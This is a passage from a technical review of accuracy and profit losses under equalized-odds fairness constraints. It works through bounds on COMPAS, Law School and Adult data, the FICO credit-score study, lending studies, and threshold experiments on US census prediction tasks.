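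The upper limit is also loose when one label is rare, because the replacement step in the proof adds (1 − 2α)f_b. With a base rate of 24% and an FPR of 8%, this term raises the limit by 4 percentage points that no classifier can achieve. Stopping the proof one line earlier avoids this and gives a limit of βr plus the best accuracy on group b's ROC curve, calculated with the whole population's base rate.

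### COMPAS, Law School and Adult

Zhong and Tandon estimated their upper limits on accuracy for three datasets common in fairness research. COMPAS has records of 7,214 defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Law School has 4,862 applicants, and the label is whether they pass the bar exam. Adult has 45,222 people from a US census, and the label is whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The two groups in each dataset are Caucasians and everyone else.

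| | COMPAS | Law School | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate α | 0.4425 | 0.5223 | 0.2448 |
| Group a's share β | 0.3418 | 0.7457 | 0.1384 |
| Distance, everyone pooled | 0.5502 | 0.6110 | 0.6500 |
| Distance within group a | 0.3116 | 0.4359 | 0.5512 |
| Distance within group b | 0.3359 | 0.4216 | 0.6004 |
| Ceiling at r = 0 | 0.6954 | 0.7236 | 0.8901 |
| Ceiling at r = 0.05 | 0.7232 | 0.7432 | 0.9091 |
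| Ceiling with no constraint | 0.8009 | 0.8142 | 0.9143 |

The COMPAS column is easy to check by hand. The more common label is "does not reoffend", so the first term is 1 − 0.4425 = 0.5575. At r = 0 the smaller distance applies:

0.5575 + 0.4425 × 0.3116 = 0.695

At r = 0.05, the two lines are

L₁: 0.5575 + 0.4425 × 0.3359 + 0.3418 × 0.05 = 0.723

L₂: 0.5575 + 0.4425 × 0.3116 + 0.6582 × 0.05 = 0.728

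and the ceiling is the lower one, 0.723. With no constraint it is 0.5575 + 0.4425 × 0.5502 = 0.801.

The lines cross at an equalized odds violation of about 0.034. Below that, each additional point of violation raises the upper limit on accuracy by 0.66 points, and above it by only 0.34. The fairness-constrained limit reaches the unconstrained limit at a violation of 0.28 for COMPAS, 0.33 for Law School and 0.09 for Adult.

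The upper limit on accuracy with zero violation is below the unconstrained upper limit by 10.6 points for COMPAS, 9.1 for Law School and 2.4 for Adult. These differences don't measure the accuracy lost to equalized odds, because the true maximum accuracy can be any distance below the upper limit in either case. To prove that equalized odds reduces accuracy, one needs a real model that is more accurate than the zero-violation limit.

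### What real models reach

Zhong and Tandon (2023), in *Learning Fair Classifiers via Min-Max F-divergence Regularization*, had already trained ordinary neural networks without a fairness rule on the same datasets, using the same training and test split.

| | COMPAS | Law School | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at zero violation | 69.5% | 72.4% | 89.0% |
| Ordinary network | 68.0% | 76.4% | 84.3% |
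| Ceiling with no constraint | 80.1% | 81.4% | 91.4% |
| Sum of the network's TPR and FPR gaps | 0.102 | 0.284 | 0.017 |

Only the Law School network is more accurate than its zero-violation ceiling. If that ceiling is right, equalizing odds exactly would lower the network's accuracy by at least 4 points. The ceilings for COMPAS and Adult don't rule out equalizing odds exactly without any loss of accuracy.

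The Adult network already almost satisfies equalized odds between these groups. Neither the TPR gap nor the FPR gap can exceed 0.017, so the developer could move both groups to the worse of their two TPRs and the worse of their two FPRs and lose at most 1.7 points of accuracy. The resulting accuracy would be about 82.6%, more than 6 points below the ceiling. The ceiling therefore does not seem tight for Adult, although Zhong and Tandon described the fit as tight after plotting three fairness methods under their ceilings.

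The ceilings also depend on estimated distances. In effect, Zhong and Tandon trained small neural networks to give high outputs to positives and low outputs to negatives, then took the difference between the average outputs. A small network may not find the best way to separate the labels, so with unlimited data this procedure gives a lower bound on the distance. A ceiling calculated from a lower bound may be too low, and real classifiers could then legitimately exceed it. With limited data, a network can also fit chance patterns in its sample, which makes the estimated distance too large.

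For Law School, the 4-point cost would vanish only if the smaller of the two distances were 0.51 instead of 0.42. The network's 76.4% also has a standard error of about 1 point, because it comes from only 1,459 test cases. A real cost seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

The COMPAS distances don't fit together. The pooled distance is 0.55, yet neither within-group distance is above 0.34. Pooling can increase the distance, because group membership itself helps to predict the label when base rates differ, but there is a limit to how much. Suppose the positives had the same mix of groups as the negatives. The pooled distance would then be at most a weighted average of the within-group distances, so no more than the larger one. Changing the mix to the true one adds at most the difference between group a's share of the positives and its share of the negatives:

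pooled distance ≤ larger within-group distance + |η − γ|

For COMPAS, the two shares would have to differ by at least 21 percentage points. In the counts from ProPublica, the news organisation that published the data, white defendants were 30% of those who reoffended and 38% of those who didn't, a difference of 8 points. With that difference, the pooled distance can't be above about 0.41, so at least one of the three estimates is wrong.

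The pooled estimate is the most likely source of the error. A distance of 0.55 would mean that some rule has a TPR 55 points above its FPR. That rule's FPR could be at most 0.45, and its accuracy would be at least 75%, but the ordinary network reached only 68%. Reducing the pooled distance to 0.41 lowers the unconstrained ceiling from 80% to 74%, which removes more than half of the apparent 10.6-point cost.

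### Data on which fairness removes all the benefit of prediction

Always predicting the more common label gives the trivial accuracy, max(α, 1 − α). In *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) prove that on some data, no classifier satisfying equal opportunity can exceed this accuracy, even if it randomizes its predictions. Such data exist for any set of at least two feature values. The limit also applies to equalized odds, which is a stricter condition than equal opportunity.

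One of their examples has a single yes-or-no feature. Here it is scaled to 800 people.

| Group | Feature | Positives | Negatives | Chance of being positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 135 | 165 | 45% |
| A | 1 | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| B | 0 | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 160 | 40 | 80% |

Approving everyone is correct for 520 of the 800 people, or 65%. The most accurate rule refuses the 300 people in the first row, because 165 of them are negative and 135 are positive. This raises accuracy to 68.75%. But it approves every positive in B and only 75 of the 210 positives in A.

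To equalize the TPRs, the classifier must also refuse positives in B. Suppose it refuses 10% of the positives in each group. In A, it refuses 21 positives and about 26 negatives from the first row, a gain of about 5 correct decisions. In B, it refuses 31 positives and at best about 10 negatives, a loss of about 21. Refusing a larger share makes the total worse, so the best fair rule is to approve everyone. Equal opportunity therefore removes the entire 3.75-point gain from prediction, and so does equalized odds, because it is stricter.

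With no violation of equalized odds, Zhong and Tandon's upper limit on accuracy for these data is 67.5%, which is 2.5 points above the true maximum. The bound one line earlier in their proof is exactly 65%, equal to the true maximum.

The result requires uncertain labels. If the features determined the label, a perfect classifier would exist and would satisfy both criteria. Pinzón and colleagues also show that the problem cannot arise for equal opportunity if each group contains some people who are more likely positive than negative and some who are more likely negative. Group B in the example has nobody who is more likely negative. When the condition holds and negatives are the majority, a developer can start by refusing everyone, then approve a small random fraction of the likely positives in each group. Each approval is more likely to be right than wrong, and the developer can choose the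 fractions to make the TPRs equal. If positives are the majority, the developer starts by approving everyone and refuses a small random fraction of the likely negatives instead.

That reassurance doesn't extend to equalized odds, as an invented example with two groups of equal size shows. Group A has a base rate of 60%, and its only feature is present in 90% of positives and 75% of negatives. Group B has a base rate of 20%, and the classifier can predict it perfectly. Both groups contain likely positives and likely negatives. Without a constraint, accuracy is 64% in A and 100% in B, or 82% overall. Equal opportunity allows at least 81%, since it only requires lowering B's TPR to 90%. Equalized odds also requires B's FPR to match A's. Apart from the two constant classifiers, the best corner of A's hull has an FPR of 0.75 and a TPR of 0.9, which gives an overall accuracy of 51%. Predicting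 negative for everyone gives 60%, so this trivial classifier is the best one under equalized odds, 22 points below the unconstrained accuracy.

### A ceiling that ignores the ROC curve

Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They wanted a ceiling for all fairness methods applied to one type of model, such as a particular neural network. An earlier approach by Kim and colleagues flipped some of a trained model's decisions at random, and other methods could beat the resulting curve. Chai and colleagues instead treat each group's TPR and true negative rate (TNR, which is 1 − FPR) as free numbers. They choose the numbers that maximize overall accuracy, subject to these limits:

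- Every rate lies between 0 and 1.
- Overall accuracy is no higher than that of the ordinary model.
- Accuracy in each group is no higher than the best that ordinary training reached there, using either everyone's data or that group's data alone.
- The TPR gap and the TNR gap add up to no more than the tolerance.

The resulting curves for COMPAS, Adult and CelebA (about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces) are almost flat. Chai and colleagues take this as evidence that equalized odds and accuracy do not inherently conflict.

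The limits omit the ROC curve, though, so the method can miss a loss of accuracy. In the shared-curve example, the best accuracy is 81% in each group and overall. If both groups have a TPR and a TNR of 0.81, every limit holds and the violation is zero, so the estimated loss is zero. But no classifier can reach those rates, because at an FPR of 0.19 the curve only reaches a TPR of 0.69. Exact equality actually lowers accuracy by 6 points.

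The same thing can happen on real data. At exact equality, the method sets a common TPR and a common TNR. If the groups' base rates differ, it can often find values that bring both groups to their maximum accuracy at once. It lacks this freedom when base rates are equal, because equal error rates then mean equal accuracies. In the example where one group was harder to predict, it correctly gives 70%. The method therefore tends to produce a nearly flat curve when base rates differ, whether or not equality reduces accuracy.

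Chai and colleagues also measured real classifiers, which gave more informative results. Their own method retrains only the last layer of a trained network, with a separate constant for each group and a penalty for unequal error rates. The groups are Black and white defendants in COMPAS, and men and women in the other two datasets. The gaps in the table are sums.

| | COMPAS | Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
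| Accuracy, ordinary network | 65.6% | 85.2% | 82.7% |
| Sum of gaps | 0.389 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Accuracy after retraining | 63.9% | 83.5% | 81.5% |
| Sum of gaps after retraining | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| Estimated loss at exact equality | 1.3 points | 4.4 points | 2.9 points |

All six methods lost accuracy on all three datasets, by between 1.0 and 3.2 points. These figures are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of up to 1.5 points, so small differences between methods mean little. The evidence for an overall loss is stronger, because all eighteen results show one.

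The last row of the table comes from a formula, not a trained classifier. The formula assumes that the network's outputs follow bell curves of the same width in every group and for both labels. Solving it also requires the positives and negatives to be equally far apart in both groups, so it leaves out any loss that arises because one group is harder to predict. Even so, Chai and colleagues' estimates range from 1.3 to 4.4 points, which is hard to reconcile with a flat frontier.

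### Inherent loss and loss from the method

In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) divide algorithmic discrimination into an aleatoric part, which is inherent in the data, and an epistemic part, which is due to the developer's choices. They measure the aleatoric part by the true frontier, which is the highest accuracy attainable at each level of equalized odds violation with unlimited data and computing power. The epistemic part is the gap between a real classifier's accuracy and the frontier at the same level of violation.

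In the shared-curve example, a developer who kept only the yes-or-no decisions lost almost 12 points of accuracy. Six of those points are inherent in the data, and the rest come from discarding the score.

Calculating the true frontier requires knowing which combinations of TPR and FPR some classifier can produce. Wang and colleagues use a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1953. A classifier's decision is a summary of a person's features, so it can't carry more information than the features do. If players bet on someone's group and label, a player who sees only the decision can never expect to win more than one who sees all the features, whatever the payoffs. The converse also holds under Blackwell's theorem, so if a set of error rates passes this test for every possible game, some classifier produces it.

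The test rejects the impossible point from the shared-curve example. The game here is to guess the labels of people in group A, with payoffs that weight positives and negatives equally. A player who saw decisions with a TPR and TNR of 0.81 would be right 81% of the time, but a player who saw the features could be right at most 75% of the time, because the distance within the group is 0.5.

There are infinitely many games, so the algorithm adds them one at a time. It finds the most accurate error rates that satisfy the fairness rule, searches for the game that those rates fail by the widest margin, adds that game as a constraint and repeats. Each round lowers the ceiling or leaves it unchanged. The first round's ceiling, computed before any game was added, was close to 100% at every tolerance. Chai and colleagues' caps on accuracy prevent a ceiling that high, but they don't replace the test.

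Wang and colleagues ran 20 rounds on Adult and COMPAS, then compared the ceiling with existing fairness methods. Two of these, Reduction and FairProjection, came very close to it when they started from a nearly optimal classifier. The results were similar on German Credit, a set of loan records, and on a survey of US high-school students with four racial groups and five levels of mathematics score. The true frontier lies between what a method achieves and the ceiling, so a narrow gap leaves little uncertainty about where it is. Researchers had published nearly 400 fairness algorithms by then, and Wang and colleagues concluded that developing more for these standard datasets would bring diminishing returns.

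The agreement is partly due to the set-up. Wang and colleagues treated each dataset as the whole population and tested classifiers on their training data. This removes sampling error, which is sensible for checking an upper limit, but classifiers used on new people will do worse. They also grouped ages, working hours and other details into broad bands, and a classifier given the finer values might have a higher frontier.

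Wang and colleagues then made one group harder to predict by deleting data. In Adult, they erased each feature of each woman's record with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70%, while keeping the probability at 10% for men. In COMPAS, they did the same for Black defendants and kept white defendants at 10%. They filled each gap with the feature's most common value. As the probability rose, the ceiling fell, and Reduction's accuracy fell substantially too. Most of the loss was now inherent in the data the classifier received, so a better fairness algorithm could have recovered little of it. In that situation, they recommend collecting the missing data rather than choosing a more complex model.

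## Credit scores: a large loss of profit under exact equality

In the paper that named equalized odds, Hardt and colleagues tested it on American credit scores. They calculated that a lender meeting the criterion exactly would make 80.2% of the maximum profit it could make without that constraint. The loss looks far larger than the few points of accuracy lost on COMPAS, Adult and CelebA, partly because profit weights mistakes differently than accuracy does.

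### The scores and the profit model

The data come from the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) and cover 301,536 TransRisk scores from 2003, produced by the credit-reporting agency TransUnion. These are FICO scores, proprietary ratings from 300 to 850 that US lenders widely use to predict credit risk. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months. The four groups are Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people. Hardt and colleagues worked from summary statistics for each group: its size, the distribution of its scores and the share of people at each score who did not default.

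The data do not include lenders' profits, so Hardt and colleagues had to assume a profit model. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, and about 82% of people at that score did not default. The researchers therefore assumed that a lender breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting. If such a lender earns 18 units on a repaid loan, it must lose 82 on a default (0.82 × 18 = 0.18 × 82), so one default cancels the profit on about four and a half repaid loans.

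They then found the most profitable thresholds under five rules.

| Rule | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group can have its own threshold | 100% |
| One threshold | The same cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same, plus equal approval rates among defaulters | 80.2% |
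| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates overall | 69.8% |

Using one threshold for everyone loses only 0.7% of profit, which suggests that race adds little information about default once a lender knows the score. But with a single threshold, Black people who would repay a loan are much less likely to get one than white or Asian people who would repay.

### Why equalized odds lowers profit more than equal opportunity

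To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender lowers the threshold for groups whose good borrowers tend to have low scores and raises it for the others. It then approves some people below the break-even point and refuses some above it, which loses 7.2% of profit. Each group stays on its own ROC curve, so the lender still benefits from the score's better predictions for white people. At the shared true positive rate, the lender approves a smaller share of white defaulters than of defaulters in the other groups.

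Equalized odds removes that benefit and reduces profit by another 12.6% of the maximum. All four groups must now have the same true and false positive rates, and the point those rates define can't be above any group's ROC curve.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 800 of 1,000 white applicants would repay a loan, and the lender can approve 80% of them while approving only 10% of the 200 who would default. If each repaid loan earns 18 and each default loses 82, the profit is 640 × 18 − 20 × 82 = 9,880. In a second group with the same base rate, approving 80% of those who would repay means approving 20% of those who would default. Equal opportunity allows this difference, but equalized odds does not. A lender that keeps the true positive rate at 80% must then approve 20% of white defaulters too. Its profit on white applicants falls by 17%, to 8,240, and no additional applicant who would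 repay gets a loan.

The lender can recover a little profit by being stricter with everyone. If the second group's curve also passes through the point with a 10% false positive rate and a 70% true positive rate, the lender can use that point for both groups and earn 8,440 per 1,000 applicants. But it then refuses 80 more good borrowers in each group. Hardt and colleagues also found in the real scores that equalized odds made lending more conservative and made loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would repay.

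White people made up about three-quarters of the records with both a score and an outcome. This is the expensive case from the earlier two-group example, in which the badly predicted group is a minority and the lender has to make worse decisions about the majority.

Hardt and colleagues do not name the group that sets the limit. Small and colleagues' exact solution for credit scores in the same four groups suggests that it is Hispanic applicants, the only group to keep a single fixed threshold. A low ROC curve means that the score predicts default less well in a group, not that the group defaults more often. A lender with a different break-even rate would choose a different point, where another group's curve might be the lowest.

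For the other three groups, a lottery decides who gets a loan within part of the score range. Several score ranges would produce the same error rates, and Hardt and colleagues chose the one containing the fewest people. For white applicants, the lottery replaces a fairly accurate decision with a random one, so some good borrowers lose loans to people with lower scores.

### What the 80.2% figure depends on

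Hardt and colleagues did not report how much accuracy fell alongside the 19.8% loss of profit, and the two losses can differ widely. Profit is what remains after losses on bad loans, and each default is expensive, so a few more mistakes can remove a large share of it. In the invented example, approving 20 more white defaulters lowered profit by 17% but accuracy by only two points, from 82% to 80%.

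The figure also depends on which lender is the baseline. The maximum-profit lender uses race to set its thresholds, which US lenders generally may not do. A lender satisfying equalized odds earns 19.2% less profit than one using a single threshold for everyone.

The study covers only exact equality, but its results also give an upper bound on the profit lost to a partial correction. Choosing between the maximum-profit rule and the equalized-odds rule by a fair coin flip would halve every gap in error rates and keep 90.1% of the maximum profit, so halving the violation need not lose more than 9.9%. The smallest possible loss may be lower, but nobody calculated that part of the frontier.

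The size of the loss also depends on the outcome chosen. At a score of 620, about 18% of people default on some account, but only about 2% default on a given new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account because the higher rate better illustrates the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds, so their result is a poor estimate of what a typical lender would lose. The break-even rate is also an assumption. A lender that could profit from almost anyone would approve nearly everyone under all five rules, and equality would cost it very little.

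Finally, Hardt and colleagues could change the thresholds on the score but could not retrain the model behind it or add information about borrowers. A better score might raise the lowest ROC curve and reduce the loss.

### Newer credit data

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, tested eight fairness methods on seven credit datasets ranging from 1,000 to 307,511 applicants, comparing applicants under 25 with older ones. They favour equalized odds for lending because both kinds of error can harm the applicant. Someone wrongly refused misses an opportunity, while someone who gets a loan they can't repay ends up in debt and finds it harder to borrow later.

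Reducing their measure of violation below 0.2 lowered profit by an average of 4.91%, while reducing it to zero lowered profit by more than 35%. This fits the general pattern that the last reductions cause the largest losses. However, the measure averages signed gaps, as AIF360's does, so opposite gaps can cancel out and a value of zero doesn't guarantee equalized odds. A value of 0.2 is also a loose standard, since it allows a 20-point gap in both rates.

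The 35% loss probably overstates how much profit a lender must give up to satisfy equalized odds. Kozodoi and colleagues assumed that a repaid loan earns 26.6% of the amount lent, and their assumptions about default imply an average loss of 27.5% on a defaulted loan. Approving everyone satisfies equalized odds exactly. At the default rates in the seven datasets (4% to 33%), it would earn on average about 26% less than a perfect scorecard, and the gap from a real scorecard would be smaller. If the 35% is an average across datasets, as the 4.91% is, a lender could have earned more by approving every applicant. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the methods tested.

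The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues did especially badly. On average it lowered profit by 59.7% and left the measured violation 11% higher than with no correction. Sampling error may be part of the reason. Kozodoi and colleagues fitted the method on one sample and tested it on another, and applicants under 25 were only 2% of one dataset and 4% of a second. The FICO calculation avoids this problem by treating the error rates as known exactly.

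Studies from 2026 report smaller losses, but for other fairness criteria. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Reweighting the training data lowered the area under the ROC curve by 1.1 points and raised the ratio of approval rates between groups to 0.85, where 1 means equality. Training the model against a second one that tries to predict the applicant's group gave a ratio of 0.84 and an area under the curve of 0.765, compared with 0.792 for an ordinary neural network. The study had no direct record of ethnicity and inferred group membership partly from surnames and postcodes.

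Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, substantially reduced disparities in predictions of consumer credit default while maintaining predictive performance, but their theory covers demographic parity and equal opportunity. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) reports cutting the disparity in effort between applicants, its own measure, by more than 80% with only a modest fall in profit. None of these results involves equalizing false positive rates, the step that lowered profit most in the FICO study, so they can't show whether the 19.8% loss would be smaller today.

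### Who bears the loss, and when a lender could reduce it

Hardt and colleagues defend the loss of profit by arguing that it falls mainly on the lender, who can reduce it by improving its predictions. A lender that only maximizes profit has little reason to study a small group whose repayment its score predicts badly, because it can refuse most of the group, including good borrowers it fails to recognise, and lose little profit. Under equal opportunity, it must approve that group's good borrowers at the same rate as other groups', so poor prediction leads to more defaults, which the lender must absorb. Equalized odds strengthens the incentive to predict better, because poor prediction for one small group lowers the profit on every group, as it lowered accuracy in the earlier two-group example.

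Borrowers also bear some of the loss. Good borrowers in every group get slightly fewer loans, and the additional defaulters the lender approves may end up worse off. If better data would cost more than the profit it would recover, the lender may accept the stricter lending.

The argument works best when the score is poor because information is missing. *Making AI Credit Decisions Fairer Without Sacrificing Performance* (Ying, 2026) describes students, recent immigrants and others with short financial histories who may be refused because lenders have too little data to judge them, even though they are no riskier. A lender could look for other evidence about these applicants. It has fewer options if most defaults follow events that nobody can foresee when the loan is made, such as illness. A lender that buys its scores from an agency can't rebuild them, but it can combine them with its own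 records.

In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) used US credit-bureau records from 2000 to 2021 to compare people in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods with everyone else. With one threshold, people in the poorer neighbourhoods who would not default were about 6 percentage points less likely to be classified as good risks. Separate thresholds greatly reduced this gap but approved more people who later defaulted. Replacing logistic regression with XGBoost, a more flexible method that combines many decision trees, improved this trade-off. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *In Consumer Credit Markets, Can Fairness and Profits Rise Simultaneously*, a lender that adopted both the better model and separate thresholds could increase both fairness and profit.

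That comparison combines a better model, which raises profit, with a fairness rule, which lowers it, so a lender could earn still more by adopting the model alone. The result shows that the profit gained by upgrading a model can cover the loss from equalizing true positive rates. Meursault and colleagues equalize only those rates, so they do not measure the additional loss from equalized odds.

US law limits both remedies. Meursault and colleagues explain that lenders generally can't consider race, ethnicity or gender in lending decisions, and that it is unclear whether even separate thresholds for neighbourhoods would be legal. The same restriction can also prevent better predictions. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online lender. The lender's model underestimated risk for Black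 borrowers and overestimated it for women. Adding race and gender would correct both errors, but a lender that can't use them would have to find other data with the same effect.

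## Census predictions: thousands of models and one frontier

In Kozodoi and colleagues' credit datasets, post-processing, which adjusts the decisions of a trained model, lowered profit far more than other fairness methods did. Researchers had long assumed post-processing was inferior, and hundreds of papers claimed to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt tested those claims on US census data, using samples large enough to greatly reduce sampling error. They found that setting a separate threshold for each group on one accurate model did at least as well as every other method they tried.

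### The five census tasks

The data come from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. In 2021, Frances Ding and colleagues turned it into prediction tasks and released them as a Python package, folktables. Cruz and Hardt used five of the tasks, predicting a person's income, commuting time, health insurance coverage, employment status, and whether they recently changed address. The protected attribute is race, grouped as white, Black, Asian and other.

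The income task, ACSIncome, is a modern replacement for Adult, a dataset researchers had used for years to compare fairness methods. Adult has about 49,000 records from 1994, while ACSIncome has 1.6 million. ACSIncome also allows a larger loss of accuracy. In Adult, 24% of people earn more than $50,000, so predicting "no" for everyone is right 76% of the time. That constant prediction satisfies equalized odds, so a model with 84% accuracy can lose at most about 8 points by satisfying it too. In ACSIncome, 37% do, so a model with 80% accuracy could lose up to 17 points.

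Cruz and Hardt deliberately left out two other popular datasets. COMPAS has measurement biases and features that leak the label. German Credit has only 1,000 records, dates from 1973 to 1975, and encodes sex so that it cannot be recovered.

### A thousand models for each dataset

The experiment combined four ordinary types of model with five fairness methods. The models were gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. Two of the fairness methods, learned fair representations and the correlation remover, change the data before training. The other three change the training. Exponentiated gradient and grid search retrain a model repeatedly with different weights on the examples, and FairGBM builds the fairness constraint into gradient boosting.

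The workable pairings and the four plain models made 20 combinations. For each combination, Cruz and Hardt trained 50 models with randomly chosen settings, such as the number of trees, or 1,000 models per dataset. They did this for all five tasks, once with four racial groups and once with only white and Black people. An eleventh run used a medical survey of about 49,000 people to predict who would use medical services ten or more times in a year. Training all 11,000 models took about 20,500 hours of processor time.

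### Unprocessing

Comparing fairness methods is harder than it looks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher adds a fairness penalty to gradient boosting and gets 79% accuracy at a violation of 0.05. Group thresholds on a logistic regression get 77% at the same violation, so the penalty seems 2 points better. But gradient boosting may simply be the better model. Cruz and Hardt separate the two explanations with a procedure they call unprocessing:

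1. Keep the scores that the penalized model gives to people, and discard its decisions.
2. Choose a threshold for each group that maximizes accuracy, with no limit on the violation. Suppose this gives 82%.
3. Do the same for the logistic regression. Suppose this gives 79%.
4. Go back to the gradient boosting scores and choose the best group thresholds with a violation of at most 0.05.

In steps 2 and 3, the penalty lowered accuracy by 3 points from what its scores allowed, while thresholds lowered it by 2. If step 4 gives 80%, thresholds are the better method, and the penalized model was more accurate only because it started from better scores.

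The second common error is to compare thresholds that meet equalized odds exactly with a method that leaves a small violation. Step 4 corrects this by giving the thresholds the same tolerance as the other method.

Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models on a validation set and picked the most accurate one, ignoring fairness. They then used their linear programme to find its best group thresholds at tolerances of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on separate test data.

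Unprocessing hardly changes ordinary models because their scores are usually close to calibrated in every group, meaning that among people with a score of 0.7, about 70% are positive in each group. A positive prediction is then more likely right than wrong whenever the score is above 0.5, so the most accurate threshold is the same for everyone. Unprocessing changes models trained with a fairness constraint a lot. On ACSIncome, it moved them into the same region of high accuracy and high violation as the ordinary models. This suggests that the constraint had mostly changed the models' decision thresholds and had little effect on how they ranked people.

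### Thresholds matched or beat everything else

On all five tasks, the most accurate model with thresholds applied matched or beat every other model at every level of violation, within 95% confidence intervals. The same was true in the runs with two groups and on the medical survey, although the intervals there were much wider.

In three of the five main runs, the model Cruz and Hardt chose for accuracy alone had been trained with a fairness method. They conclude that these methods sometimes help by producing better scores. One reason may be computing time, since exponentiated gradient takes about ten times as long to train as plain gradient boosting. Choosing thresholds takes a few seconds once the scores exist.

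| Task | Rows | Accuracy with no fairness limit | Fairness method used by the winner | Winner's violation with two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 1.6 million | 80.2% (random forest) | None | 0.16 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 1.1 million | 80.8% | None | Under 0.1 |
| ACSTravelTime | 1.4 million | 71.3% | Correlation remover | Under 0.1 |
| ACSMobility | 0.6 million | 77.0% | Grid search | Under 0.01 |
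| ACSEmployment | 2.3 million | 83.1% | Correlation remover | Under 0.01 |

The accuracies and winning methods are for four groups, and all the winning methods were forms of gradient boosting. The random forest figure for ACSIncome comes from *Achieving equalized odds on real-world ACS data (ACSIncome)*, a worked example for the error-parity software.

The comparison covers only five fairness methods with usable software, out of hundreds that researchers have proposed, and only data in tables. Cruz and Hardt leave images and text to future work.

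### Flat curves and a steep end

Cruz and Hardt published the frontiers as plots, but the random forest example gives numbers for ACSIncome. With no fairness limit, the model was 80.2% accurate on test data and had a violation of 0.355. With a tolerance of 0.05, accuracy was 79.9%, so removing most of the violation lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

The example doesn't report accuracy at exact equality, but its rates are enough to calculate a lower bound. These are the groups' positions at a tolerance of 0.05, on the data used to choose the thresholds.

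| Group | Share of people | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 81% | 14.6% | 70.2% |
| Black | 9% | 12.8% | 65.2% |
| Asian | 6% | 10.3% | 70.2% |
| Other | 4% | 14.8% | 65.2% |

The "other" group has the highest false positive rate and is tied for the lowest true positive rate. The remaining groups can be given the same rates, because a classifier can always be made worse. Accuracy would then be about 77.7%. Exact equality therefore lowers accuracy by at most about 2.5 points from the unconstrained model, and a different set of shared rates may lower it less. Accuracy changes very little as the violation shrinks to 0.05, but it could fall much faster after that, by up to 2.2 points between 0.05 and zero.

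At a shared threshold, groups in which a smaller share of people earn over $50,000 tend to have lower true positive rates. The developer can mostly fix this by lowering the thresholds for the smaller groups while barely changing the threshold for the 81% of people who are white, which is probably why part of the frontier is flat.

In the table, the true positive rates are exactly 5 points apart, the largest gap the tolerance allows, but the false positive rates are only 4.6 points apart. The limit on false positives therefore has no effect, and equal opportunity at the same tolerance would give the same thresholds and accuracy. In the FICO study, by contrast, most of the loss of profit came from also equalizing false positive rates.

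For two of the other tasks, ACSMobility and ACSEmployment, the violation is under 1 percentage point when the data include only white and Black people (see the last column of the earlier table). As with the Adult network, exact equality can't lower accuracy by more than the violation, so the curves for both tasks are almost flat. Cruz and Hardt advise against using these two-group versions to compare fairness methods, because ordinary models already come so close to equality.

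Meeting a tolerance on one sample also doesn't guarantee meeting it on new people. In the error-parity example, thresholds that met the 0.05 limit on one sample had a violation of 0.081 on the test data. The smallest group had 12,570 people in the first sample, and only some of them earned over $50,000, so chance can easily shift that group's true positive rate by a percentage point or more. The method in Hou and Zhang's *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) keeps the violation below the tolerance with a probability that the developer chooses, but it loses some further accuracy.

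### Why more groups make equality harder

On ACSIncome, the most accurate model had a violation of 0.38 with four groups and 0.16 with two. This is partly because the violation is the largest TPR or FPR gap between any two groups. Two groups have only one gap of each kind, while four groups form six pairs and so have twelve gaps in total.

More groups also make exact equality harder to reach. The common point has to lie inside every group's ROC hull, so each additional hull either shrinks the available region or leaves it unchanged. Even a very small group can shrink it a great deal. In the earlier example, a classifier was right for 90% of group A and 70% of group B. Suppose each group is now 48% of the population and the remaining 4% belong to group C, for which the classifier is right 60% of the time, with a false positive rate of 0.4 and a true positive rate of 0.6. All base rates are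 50%.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 79.2% |
| A and B equal, C left alone | 69.6% |
| All three equal | 60.0% |

Including C lowers accuracy by another 9.6 points, although C is only 4% of the population and its own decisions don't change. Like C, the smallest group in ACSIncome is about 4% of the population and is the worst predicted at the solution above. The loss there is far smaller because its error rates are close to those of the other groups.

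Leaving small groups out of the analysis lowers the measured cost but hides any unfairness towards them. The drop from 0.38 to 0.16 came from removing Asian people and the "other" group from the data, which did not improve the decisions they would get.

### Cases where thresholds fail

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, had shown that adjusting a finished model can be far from optimal. In one of their constructions, half of all people are positive and the developer knows two things about each person. One is their group, 1 or 0, which matches the true label 95% of the time. The other is a feature that matches it 90% of the time. Among people with the same label, the group and the feature are independent. (The construction works for a range of percentages.)

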